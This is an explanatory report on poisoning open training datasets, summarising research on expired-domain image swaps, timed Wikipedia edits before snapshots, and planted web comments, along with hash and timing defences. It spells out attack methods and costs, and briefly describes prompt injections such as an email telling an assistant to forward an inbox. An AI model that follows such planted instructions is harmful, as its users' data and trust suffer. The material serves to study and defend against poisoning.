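# Training machine learning models on open public datasets: the risk of tampering, and the financial losses attributed to attacks

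## Why models are trained on open data, and how attacks and losses are counted

A machine learning model learns from examples. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its output fits a large collection of text, images or other records, then use the model on new material. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn mostly from web text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, most often through fine-tuning, which means further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

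Much of this material comes from open datasets, which are collections of training data that the public can download, whatever the licence. Strangers wrote most of the text and can often still change it, and nobody reads all of it before training begins. Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

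People also attribute financial losses to attacks on machine learning systems. The best-known figure, $77 million from a tax fraud in China, comes from people deceiving a system already in use, not from tampering with training data. The risk of tampering and the losses attributed to attacks therefore need separate evidence.

### Why developers use open data

Developers train models on open data mainly because they need so much of it. They count text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites a scaling rule under which a model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. No team can write that much text or check it line by line. The web also supplies free labels. Large image collections pair each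 picture with a caption that software copied from the surrounding page, so developers don't have to pay people to describe billions of pictures.

Turning a web crawl into usable training text requires extraction, filtering and deduplication. This curation takes engineers and a great deal of computing, and it makes little sense for every university group to repeat it. The documentation for *FineWeb*, an English web corpus from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, lists sharing this burden as one of its aims.

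Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) published *DataComp-LM* for another reason, which was to make datasets easier to compare. Researchers had been testing datasets on models with different designs and training budgets, so nobody could tell whether the data or the model explained the results. Their benchmark, DCLM, fixes the training recipe and lets participants change only the data. The smallest entry needs about 26 hours on a single H100, a common data-centre chip, and the largest about 7,300 hours. Rankings at the small scales mostly hold at the larger ones, so a group that can't crawl the web itself can still learn something about which data work.

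Reproducibility is another reason to train on open data. *OLMo* (2024) points out that developers who release a model often withhold its pretraining data or document it too thinly for anyone to repeat the work. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) responded with a public corpus of three trillion tokens, and *Dolma* (2024) gives transparency and the gap between commercial and open models as the motives. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the corpus's successor, Dolma 3, and the models Ai2 trained on it.

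Most of these corpora draw on Common Crawl, a foundation that crawls the web and publishes what it collects. Their sizes are:

| Corpus | Tokens | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Pool | 240 trillion | Unfiltered text from all Common Crawl data before 2023 | Li and colleagues |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | A filtered selection from DCLM-Pool | Li and colleagues |
| FineWeb | 18.5 trillion | Filtered English web text, 2013 to June 2025 | Hugging Face |
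| Dolma 3 pool | 9.31 trillion | Web pages, science PDFs, code, mathematics, encyclopedias | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 5.93 trillion | The selection from the pool on which Olmo 3 trained | Ettinger and colleagues |

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an earlier, smaller version of FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. The larger figure dates from July 2025, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still gives it in September of that year.

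Published dataset sizes also include a lot of repeated text. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which presents a competing corpus, estimates that only about 1.0 trillion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens would remain after deduplication across the whole dataset. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained that way did better in their tests. A page that stays unchanged on the web for years, including one planted by an attacker, can therefore enter FineWeb many times.

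It is harder to establish what data closed developers use. Li and colleagues found that even for Llama, Mistral and Gemma, models whose weights anyone can download, the training sets were not public and the documentation described them only coarsely. They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters on DCLM-Baseline. It scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 63% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 66% for Llama 3 8B. Filtered public web text is evidently enough to reach that level, which is some indirect evidence about what Mistral and Meta used but does not show that they used the same text. They very probably take a lot from the public web, but an outsider cannot tell which pages, from which date, or whether a particular tampered page was among them.

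### From a web page to a training set

FineWeb's documentation reproduces a record of a page that Common Crawl's software fetched on the evening of 15 October 2021. The page, from the British edition of the recipe site Allrecipes, gave instructions for a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée. FineWeb keeps a short description from it, 69 tokens long, along with the page's address, the time of capture and the name of the archive file that holds the original.

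Before that evening, the site's staff, or anyone with a stolen staff password, could have written anything on the page. If the site took comments, any visitor could have too. If the domain had lapsed, its next buyer could have replaced the whole page.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) describe who controls whether text added to a website reaches a model's training data. Site owners decide whether outsiders can add text. Crawl operators and model developers decide what the crawl captures, and developers decide what survives filtering. An attacker who posts a comment has no direct control over what happens to it afterward.

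Site owners lose most of their influence over the data once their pages are crawled. They can ask crawlers to stay away through a file named robots.txt, but once Common Crawl has stored a copy of a page, later edits to the live page do not change that copy. The edits enter the archive only if a later crawl captures the page again, which may well happen soon. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, all captured between 7 and 20 August.

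Next, software extracts the text from each page, removing menus, layout code and other clutter and keeping what it classifies as content. FineWeb used trafilatura, while DCLM and Dolma 3 used Resiliparse, which is faster. The choice of extraction method affects quality. Li and colleagues gained at least 2.5 points on their core score by switching from Common Crawl's ready-extracted text to either program. It also determines whether a comment at the foot of a page reaches the corpus. Whoever runs or maintains the extraction software could change the text at this stage, but an outside attacker would have to break in first.

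Filtering removes most of the crawled pages. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Block lists, limits on length and symbols, checks for repetition and a language filter cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and removing repeated passages inside documents left 9.7 billion. The final training mix holds 3.15 billion web documents. These cuts offer less protection against tampering than they appear to. Deduplication still keeps one copy of each text, and the other filters target spam, junk and foreign languages, so they can miss a fluent, well-formatted lie. Ai2 also publishes its filters, which helps others check its work but lets an attacker test a text against them before posting it.

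Some details of the recipe have consequences for tampering. From each cluster of near-identical documents, Ettinger and colleagues keep the one with the latest crawl date, so if somebody alters a few sentences of a page that earlier crawls captured clean, the altered version stays. They also repeat high-scoring text, up to seven times for the best of it, so a planted page that the quality classifier scores highly can gain weight in training. The classifier was itself trained partly on open collections of chatbot conversations, which could also be tampered with.

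After filtering, the maintainers upload the dataset and can still change it. Since 2024, Hugging Face has reprocessed 11 of FineWeb's crawls because of a deduplication bug, added about 400 billion tokens that an earlier run had missed, and removed some domains after a legal notice. These were ordinary repairs, recorded in a public changelog, and the old versions remain available. But anyone who obtained the same write access could tamper with the data. Finally, the developer who downloads the dataset decides how much of each source to use in training. In Dolma 3 Mix, for example, web pages from Common Crawl supply 76% of the tokens.

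### Links, snapshots and files

Open datasets reach their users in different forms, and the form determines when an outsider can still interfere.

Some maintainers publish only a list of links. Carlini and colleagues write such a dataset as a set of pairs (*url*, *c*), where *url* is an address and *c* is a caption or label. The maintainer looked at the address at time *t*, and the user downloads from it at a later time *t′*. In split-view poisoning, an attacker who controls the address at *t′* changes what the user receives. LAION-5B, with five billion image addresses and captions, takes this form. Its images would fill several hundred terabytes, and besides storage, maintainers of such lists worry about privacy and copyright if they redistribute the content. They could publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. A user could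 then detect a swapped image, but would also reject images that a site had only resized.

A periodic snapshot removes the gap between *t* and *t′* because every user downloads the same stored copy. Common Crawl and Wikipedia both publish such snapshots. An attacker then has to change the content before the snapshot is taken. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes a short-lived malicious edit just before a scheduled snapshot. If moderators undo the edit an hour later, the snapshot still contains it.

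FineWeb is a hosted file, meaning that users download the finished text from a repository. To tamper with it after release, an attacker needs access to the repository or a user who takes an altered copy from somebody else. Some datasets mix forms. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* contains files only for the web pages and science PDFs. For code, mathematics, scientific preprints and Wikipedia, the documentation refers users to other repositories, three of which belong to other groups.

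### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who changed it and when. FineWeb includes a fair amount of this information. Each record has a web address and a capture time, which are enough to find the original page in Common Crawl's archive and compare it with the record, but not to identify who wrote the text.

Each time a dataset is reused, the record of where its data came from gets longer, and steps can be left out. The scientific preprints in Dolma 3 come from a dataset named Proof-Pile-2, whose makers took them from another, RedPajama, with a cut-off in April 2023. Ettinger and colleagues describe both steps in their paper, but the documentation of the Dolma 3 pool links directly to RedPajama and omits Proof-Pile-2. The omission is harmless in this case, but if something turned out to be wrong with the data, someone relying on the documentation could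 overlook the dataset where the problem began.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) reports an audit of 44 collections of the smaller datasets that developers use in fine-tuning, containing 1,858 datasets in total. Annotators, guided by legal and machine learning experts, traced each dataset's sources, licence and conditions of use, and the team released a tool for searching the results. A developer might download a collection as a single item, but on average it contained about 42 datasets, each with its own origin and terms.

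An audit of this kind covers ownership and permission. Whether a dataset is properly licensed doesn't indicate whether its contents have been poisoned, but the audit does give a security investigator a list of places to look. It leaves out pretraining text, which comes from billions of pages, too many for annotators to visit.

### Kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It separates predictive systems, which classify or score things, from generative ones, which produce text or images.

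Poisoning happens before or during training, and the taxonomy lists it for both types. For example, someone could post answers across the web praising one carmaker over its rival, so that a future chatbot recommends that carmaker. A related entry, model poisoning, covers tampering with the model itself.

In an evasion attack, the attacker gives a trained model an input designed to cause a wrong decision. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed limit signs.

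Prompt injection is an attack on generative systems. The attacker places instructions in text that a deployed language model reads, such as an e-mail with a line telling an assistant to forward the whole inbox. The taxonomy calls the attack indirect when the instructions are in outside material like that e-mail rather than in what the user types.

Ordinary intrusion, such as using a stolen password to copy files from an AI company's server, has no entry of its own in the NIST index. Vassilev and colleagues define their field as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and a stolen password can be used against any kind of computer system. The two categories overlap when an intruder uses the password to rewrite a training file. It seems best to call that poisoning by means of intrusion and to record both, since the defences differ.

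The same text can also fall into different categories depending on how a model uses it. Site owners publish llms.txt files for language models to read. Common Crawl examined 584,107 of them from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few. Such text is a prompt injection when an assistant opens the file for a user. If it ends up in a pretraining corpus, it is training data, and whether it counts as poisoning depends on what its author intended.

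Data poisoning requires intent to tamper with a model's training, so neither FineWeb's deduplication bug nor spam written to fool search engines counts. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave accidental flaws such as inaccuracy out of their taxonomy. Random errors mostly average out in a large model, but an attacker's examples all push it the same way, which is why a small number can be enough. Carlini and colleagues cite attacks that worked with 0.001% of the training data, and Graf and colleagues cite a later experiment in which 250 documents were enough for a backdoor.

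A data file does not show whether someone put bad data in it deliberately. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real-world poisoning of a web-scale dataset. They suggested that earlier research had skipped the question of how an attacker would get bad data collected. Another possibility is that a successful attack would look like ordinary junk web content to anyone who found it.

### Three questions about a loss figure

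Interpreting any loss figure starts with identifying what the attacker attacked. A loss from evasion is evidence about the deployed system, but very weak evidence about its training data. A loss from a stolen password may have nothing to do with machine learning, even if the victim is an AI company.

Reported loss figures can measure different things. Direct loss is money or assets that a victim can be shown to have lost. Face value is the sum written on fraudulent documents, which can differ greatly from the direct loss. If a gang issues a false invoice for $1 million and a buyer uses it to avoid $100,000 in tax, the face value is ten times what the treasury lost. Response cost covers investigation, repair and retraining. Damages claimed are the amount a plaintiff asks for, before a court has awarded anything. A modelled loss is calculated by multiplying assumed attack frequencies by assumed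 costs, without any observed payment.

Olmo 3 illustrates how easily these can be confused. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, based on 1,024 chips running for about 56 days at $2 per chip-hour. If somebody found a backdoor in the model and Ai2 had to retrain it from scratch, a figure near that would be a fair estimate of one response cost. Today it is a modelled loss, because this has not happened. A headline calling it the damage from a poisoning attack would be wrong, both because the loss is hypothetical and because retraining is only one cost of responding to an attack. The cost of mounting an attack is a separate figure. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of a large image dataset, which is what an attacker would spend, not what a victim would lose.

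The reliability of a loss figure also depends on who reports it. A court's finding after hearing both sides is more reliable than a prosecutor's press release, and a company that reports its own loss to a regulator risks more by giving a false number than does a security firm that sells protection against the attack. Any of these sources can be wrong. Victims understate losses to protect their reputation and overstate them to insurers. Press coverage adds little unless the reporter saw the underlying records. A figure that appears in dozens of articles may come from one sentence by one person, so it is worth finding that sentence before repeating the figure.

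## Image link lists and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. Carlini and colleagues asked whether a stranger with little money could get altered examples into a real dataset. Their paper came out in 2023 and appeared the next year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

The assumed attacker has no inside knowledge and no accomplices, and the dataset's maintainers and the developers of the download software are honest. The attacker can read the published list of web addresses, as anyone can, but can't add an address or rewrite a caption, and can only change what a small number of the addresses return. Split-view poisoning requires lasting control of an address, while for frontrunning poisoning a few minutes at the right time are enough.

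### A fixed list of changing pictures

LAION-400M, released in 2021, is a list of web addresses for about 408 million images, with their captions. To train on it, a developer downloads the list and runs a program that visits each address and saves whatever comes back.

The publisher, a non-profit, includes no images in its open datasets. LAION (2023) stressed this in a statement about LAION-5B, the larger successor, after press reports that a Stanford project had found links in it to images of child abuse. The episode suggests another reason to publish addresses instead of images, besides file size and copyright. Nobody had looked at all the images, so an organisation that distributed copies would have distributed the illegal ones too.

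A caption such as "red apple on a table" stays fixed in the list, but the picture can change to whatever the current holder of the address chooses to serve. Usually that is still the person who posted the original photograph. But domain names are leased, and if the holder stops renewing one, it expires and anyone can register it. The new holder then controls every address under that name, including image addresses that a dataset maintainer recorded years before. The new holder doesn't need to guess when the next developer will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase collects the new holder's files.

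People were buying expired domains for malicious purposes long before anyone considered using them to poison training data. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier studies of lapsed domains that had belonged to banks or had hosted scripts that other websites still loaded.

### Expired domains for sale

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten datasets. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired names a registrar was selling, and left out names that a speculator already held.

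In LAION-400M, 0.71% of the images, or about 2.9 million, were on expired domains. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 41,000 images, for a year for $60, less than a fifth of a cent per image. The price is low because some domains host many images, and an attacker would start with the domains that offer the most images per dollar.

Their measurements for seven of the datasets are below. The last column comes from an experiment described further on.

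| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en (part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | over 33 |
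| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

Older lists tend to have more dead domains, judging by FaceScrub and PubFig, two collections of celebrity faces. But COYO-700M, the newest list, had a larger share of its links on expired domains than LAION-400M or CC3M.

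COYO-700M was released during the study, on 30 August 2022, and the researchers checked it the same day. An attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Collecting the list had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire before it was published.

### Who was still downloading

An expired domain only matters if people still request images from it. Many of these datasets were years old, and a laboratory might well reuse a copy it had downloaded long ago. So Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three at random, and logged the requests for a year from August 2022. They answered every image request with a "not found" reply, which download programs skip. On the home page, they explained the study and offered to return the domain to any previous owner who had let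 it lapse by mistake, but nobody contacted them.

The server received about 15 million requests a month, and the researchers had to separate dataset downloads from search crawlers and other traffic. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their six domains, including some from each domain, and at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. For CC3M, image requests came from 2,401 internet addresses a month, and only a few dozen met these criteria. Most downloaders also requested the images in the order of the published list. That order is random, so other traffic is unlikely to have followed it.

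Over six months the researchers counted more than 800 downloads, across all ten datasets, that they could have poisoned. This is probably an undercount, because the test would miss a team that split its download over several machines. But not every download leads to a trained model, and a student project looks the same in such a log as a commercial laboratory. The billion-image lists had fewer complete downloads than some much smaller ones, since developers mostly use subsets of them. In the slides for a talk about the work, Carlini and colleagues told the audience that anyone who had downloaded one of these datasets in the past six months had trusted the speaker not to poison it.

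### A thousand replaced pictures

Earlier experiments had poisoned models trained on about 3 million images, and the attacker could also write the captions. LAION-400M is more than a hundred times larger and its captions are fixed, so the researchers tested whether replacing images alone could poison a model. They made all the changes in their own copy of the data.

Carlini and colleagues trained a version of CLIP, a model that learns to give an image and its caption similar strings of numbers. Given a new image and a set of labels, it picks the label whose numbers are closest to the image's. The researchers chose a label such as "apple" and found 1,000 images in LAION-400M that were hosted on cheap expired domains and had captions containing the word. They replaced all 1,000 with one unrelated picture. Training then repeatedly pairs that picture with captions about apples, so the model's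 numbers for the picture become more similar to its numbers for "apple".

They tried this with ten labels, each with its own picture, and the model gave the planted label to 60% of the pictures. Each attempt used 0.00025% of the dataset. In a companion test, they replaced images that the dataset's index marked as unsafe with ten harmless pictures. They wanted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to reject the harmless pictures as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. This worked about 90% of the time.

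These success rates are high for such a small share of the data, but they rest on ten pictures per type of attack and a single training run, which contained all the alterations at once (about 20,000 images, or 0.005% of the dataset). The damage is also narrow, since each attack targets one chosen picture and not apples in general. Each attack used the same picture 1,000 times, so removing duplicate images before training would have eliminated nearly all the copies. An attacker could vary the copies slightly, but the experiment doesn't show whether the attack would still work.

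An attacker needs little money. The $60 purchase covers about forty times as many images as were needed for one target, but an attacker also needs suitable captions, and the experiment allowed $1,000 for finding them.

### The search for a real attack

This attack is cheap enough that somebody might already have tried it. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands and whose images had changed since a dataset's release. In CC3M, for which they had the original files, they checked every domain with more than ten images. When they compared the images by appearance, they found one domain that met both conditions. A speculator had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files found two more domains, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse, then renewed it, and had re-encoded the images.

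For LAION-400M, the researchers compared the original release of November 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022, and found no domain that met their criteria. They did find that the web changes a lot by itself. By April, 175 million images, more than two-fifths of the dataset, no longer closely matched the originals. The changes affected 4.1 million of 5.6 million domains. The researchers sampled a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes. Many still belonged to their original owners or were for sale, and none looked malicious.

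The researchers' search found no attack, which is stronger evidence than an absence of reports and makes it unlikely that anyone bought a large number of LAION-400M domains before mid-2022. A small, careful attack is harder to rule out. For LAION-400M the researchers had only CLIP embeddings of the original images, so they would have missed alterations too slight to change the embeddings. They also looked only for domains that had changed owners, so they would have missed an attacker who broke into someone else's website. A thousand swapped images would also have been hard to find among 175 million innocent changes.

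### Edits that outlive their correction

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false sentence added at a random moment is unlikely to end up in a training set. However, Wikipedia's rules prohibit crawlers from copying the live site, so developers train on complete snapshots published by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it. More than three-quarters of the training words for BERT, a Google language model from 2018, came from English Wikipedia, though the encyclopedia's share of later training sets is small.

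If an article contains a false sentence when the software copies it, the sentence stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer deletes it from the live page. An attacker who knows when the article will be copied can make the edit shortly beforehand, so that moderators have little time to remove it.

In 2022, the timing of the snapshots was easy to predict. The foundation's software copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, taking nearly a day to go through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The foundation also published live progress reports. Carlini and colleagues used the record of earlier snapshots to estimate when the software would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They tested their predictions against the public edit history and never edited an article.

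They also needed to know how long a bad edit survives. Vandalising articles to find out would have been unethical, so they searched 18 months of edit comments for words editors use when they undo something, and assumed that the edit just before was the one undone. About 32% of these reversions came more than an hour after the edit. This measure is rough because it includes honest mistakes and disputes between editors, and leaves out malicious edits that nobody caught.

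### What the 6.5% estimate means

A malicious edit can fail because it comes after the software has copied the article, or because it comes so early that a moderator undoes it first. For each article, the researchers worked out the earliest and latest times the software could have copied it. They counted an edit as on time only if it came before the earliest time, then calculated the probability that it would survive until the latest. With the best choice of timing, this probability averaged 6.5% across English Wikipedia.

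Of 1,000 well-timed malicious edits, about 65 would end up in the Wikipedia snapshot. Carlini and colleagues describe this as being able to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, which is true only if the attacker edits every article once.

The researchers give several reasons why real attackers would achieve less than the estimated 6.5%. Wikipedia limits how fast anyone can edit and blocks vandals' IP addresses, which would stop a campaign against thousands of articles early on. The researchers also picked the best timing with hindsight, though they think an attacker with more past data could come close. Other simplifications lower the estimate. It allows only one attempt per article, whereas a real attacker could restore the edit after each reversion. For an attacker targeting only twenty articles, 6.5% may well be too low, because repeated attempts would help a lot and rate limits would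 hardly matter.

The same calculation for 35 other languages gave results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, which makes the timing more predictable. Some of the lowest figures, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, probably reflect the method more than the difficulty of poisoning those editions. When edits are rare, the edit history gives only a rough idea of the time of copying, and the researchers always assumed the possibility least favorable to the attacker.

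They don't expect anyone to reach rates like 25%, for the same reasons as in English. But multilingual datasets often rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do, and some editions have few moderators. If someone did try this, a small-language edition seems the more likely target.

### Hashes and the harmless changes they reject

Cryptographic hashes can fully prevent split-view poisoning. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image beside its address, and a developer's program discards any downloaded file whose hash does not match.

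A hash check also rejects the original photograph if its owner has resized it. The researchers still had the images from a 2018 download of CC3M, and in 2023 they fetched the same addresses again. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A developer who enforced the hashes would have discarded 1.8 million available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless, and trained on a third of the original dataset.

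A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of the pictures. COYO-700M includes such hashes. But other researchers have shown that an attacker can construct a different picture with the same perceptual hash, so the check catches accidental replacements but not deliberate ones. Another option is to trust a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many separate websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the dataset would lose most of its variety.

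The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but complained that its attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from nearly every large dataset of the past decade, and that three more datasets had come out without them after the paper's first release. The reviewers are right that the attack isn't clever, but for someone deciding whether to trust a dataset, a well-known weakness that nobody has fixed is worse than an ingenious one that few people could exploit. The researchers also suspect that many developers would choose a more accurate model over a more secure one, which would explain why the weakness remains.

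A hash also doesn't protect against a picture that was already malicious when the maintainer first collected it. Developers still have to trust the maintainer to send everyone the same list. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of what each maintainer has published, like the logs that browser makers use to catch false website certificates.

### Random order and a day's delay

For snapshots, the aim is to make a malicious edit survive longer before it counts. One way is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't tell when a given article's turn will come. Let Δ be the time moderators need to undo a bad edit, and let the copying run from *t*₀ to *t*ₙ. The share of articles protected is then

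1 − Δ / (*t*ₙ − *t*₀).

The researchers estimate that a bad edit to English Wikipedia stays up for an average of 2.5 hours (Δ). If the copying takes 24 hours and the software copies the article at a random moment in that period, the chance that the copy misses the edit is 1 − 2.5/24 = 0.896, or about 90%.

The one in ten edits that still get through is more than the 6.5% estimated for Wikipedia without any defence, because the two numbers were calculated differently. The 6.5% is based on the actual spread of reversion times, with every uncertainty resolved against the attacker, while the 90% is based on the assumption that each edit lasts exactly 2.5 hours. Under that assumption, an attacker who could predict the copying to within an hour would succeed almost every time without the defence, so random order would be a real improvement. The 90% therefore can't be applied to the 6.5% to conclude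 that less than 1% of edits would survive.

Moderators undo half of bad edits within five minutes, but take more than a day to undo about a tenth. An edit that lasts that long gets into the snapshot in almost any order the articles are saved, and an attacker can improve the odds by choosing articles that few people watch. Using several accounts to restore the edit each time it is undone would make moderation even less effective.

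The researchers also propose copying the articles, waiting, and applying any corrections trusted moderators make before the snapshot is released. Extending the wait from five minutes to a full day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Only trusted moderators' changes can count, because otherwise an attacker could delete good text during the wait. This seems the better of the two defences, since it uses corrections that volunteers already make and delays the release by only a day. Neither defence would stop a plausible falsehood that no moderator recognises.

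### What maintainers had changed by 2026

The researchers wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets. By the time the paper was published, six datasets offered SHA-256 hashes for their images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. PubFig (since version 1.2) and FaceScrub already had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts for these two datasets never checked them. COYO-700M and VGG Face, another set of celebrity faces, were not among those that added hashes.

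LAION (2024) gives a slightly different account, saying that it computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 because of the poisoning study and used an older function, MD5. The difference matters little here. Experts can construct two files that share an MD5 hash, but the buyer of an expired domain would have to create a file that matches a hash LAION had already computed, which is still impractical.

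LAION also used its hashes to clean LAION-5B after withdrawing it over links to child abuse images. It compared them with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. The cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 with 5.5 billion pairs. It contains a hash and an address for each image but not the images themselves, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

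Carlini and colleagues note that the original image files of LAION-400M were not kept, so its hashes were presumably computed from a later download. If anyone had replaced an image before then, the hash would match the replacement.

Developers also have to turn the check on. Most of them use img2dataset, a free program that accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Carlini and colleagues added an option to it that compares each download with a published hash. The program computes a hash of every image by default, but compares it with the published one only if the user asks. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, shows no change to the program's code between August 2024 and April 2025, when the catalogue last checked. So by 2026 a developer can rule out split-view poisoning on the main LAION lists, but loses many good images by doing so. It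 is not known how many developers use the option.

Confusion about what a hash covers adds to the risk. In *File checksums*, Hugging Face user jwkirchenbauer asked for a way to verify a large text dataset, and a staff member replied that the company stores each large file under its own SHA-256 hash. That is enough for a dataset whose files contain the text itself. For a list of image links, it confirms only that the list arrived intact, and the images at those links could still have been replaced. An early edition of LAION-5B similarly included hashes of the addresses and captions but not of the images.

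Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the problem with Wikipedia snapshots before the paper came out. The foundation has since changed its snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. Its *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) describes a January 2026 decision to publish a new kind of export alongside the old one and to end the mid-month snapshots. It mentions neither a random order nor a waiting period for corrections. Engineers explain in the foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) that they want the new system because it lets them guarantee a level of service.

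Ending the mid-month snapshot halves an attacker's opportunities, but a poisoned snapshot now remains the newest one for a whole month. The new export could make more difference, because its software reads from a central table of current article texts, which the Wikimedia Foundation updates daily, instead of relying on the old run through the articles. That may well make the 2022 prediction method useless for the new files. But if all the articles in an export share one cut-off time, an attacker would only need to learn that time, rather than work out a separate one for each article.

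The old files are still available in any case. *Wikimedia Downloads*, the Wikimedia Foundation's download page for the snapshots, recommends the new exports and marks the old ones as deprecated. However, the foundation's engineers told worried users in early 2026 that the deprecation applies only to two sets of files, one with the full edit history and one with the current version of every page. They have no plan to remove the old system's separate file of current article text.

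## Public comments that reach web-crawl datasets

The web has a vast number of comment sections, under recipes, travel blogs and local news stories, and many of them get little attention, unlike Wikipedia, which volunteers watch closely. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues asked whether a stranger could poison a language model by posting in these sections. A commenter doesn't need to buy an expired domain or predict when a snapshot will start, but the comment still has to get through a crawl, text extraction and filtering. Carlini and colleagues did not follow poisoned text through those steps.

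### The HalfLife estimate

Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(extracted) × P(kept)

The first is the chance that a crawled page has public comments to which an attacker could add text. The second is the chance that the extraction software keeps the added comment. The third is the chance that the extracted text then gets through filtering. They put these at 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%:

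0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

If an attacker commented on every page that allowed it, about 0.13% of all crawled pages would end up in the training set with a planted comment. Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction, but multiplying the three factors gives 0.13%.

The last two factors are a better measure of the effort involved, because an attacker would skip pages that have no comments. Together they imply that about 4% of comments get through. Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. At these rates, about 73 million of them would take a comment, and about 2.9 million of those comments would survive, equal to 0.13% of all pages in the crawl. That figure is best treated as an upper limit, since an attacker is unlikely to post 73 million comments unnoticed.

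Graf and colleagues got these rates by inserting comments into stored copies of 181,857 pages that Common Crawl had captured, then running the copies through the published filters of Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live websites because that could have harmed the sites and their users. Instead, they tested posting on WordPress sites they set up on their own machines with the default settings, which allow anonymous comments. Three automated posting methods all succeeded without an account. One test comment, under a travel post, opened with a claim that its writer was Llama, Meta's language model, followed by praise for the photographs. It appeared in the extracted text whether or not the crawler had run the page's scripts.

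Researchers found 372,883 pages with comment systems in 100 archive files from a December 2025 crawl. Of these pages, 85% used WordPress, and 84,429 (23%) let people post without creating an account.

### Why filters miss a comment

The filters score each page as a whole, so whether a comment is kept depends mostly on the rest of the page. In one test, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia got a quality score about 300 times the minimum. One false sentence hardly changes the score because the classifier measures whether the text as a whole resembles good training material.

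The 5.5% survival rate fits this explanation. Ettinger and colleagues kept 3.8% of the crawled documents for their web pool. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because much of the loss in the full pipeline comes from comparing pages across 104 crawls. Still, pages with planted comments seem to survive about as often as pages in general.

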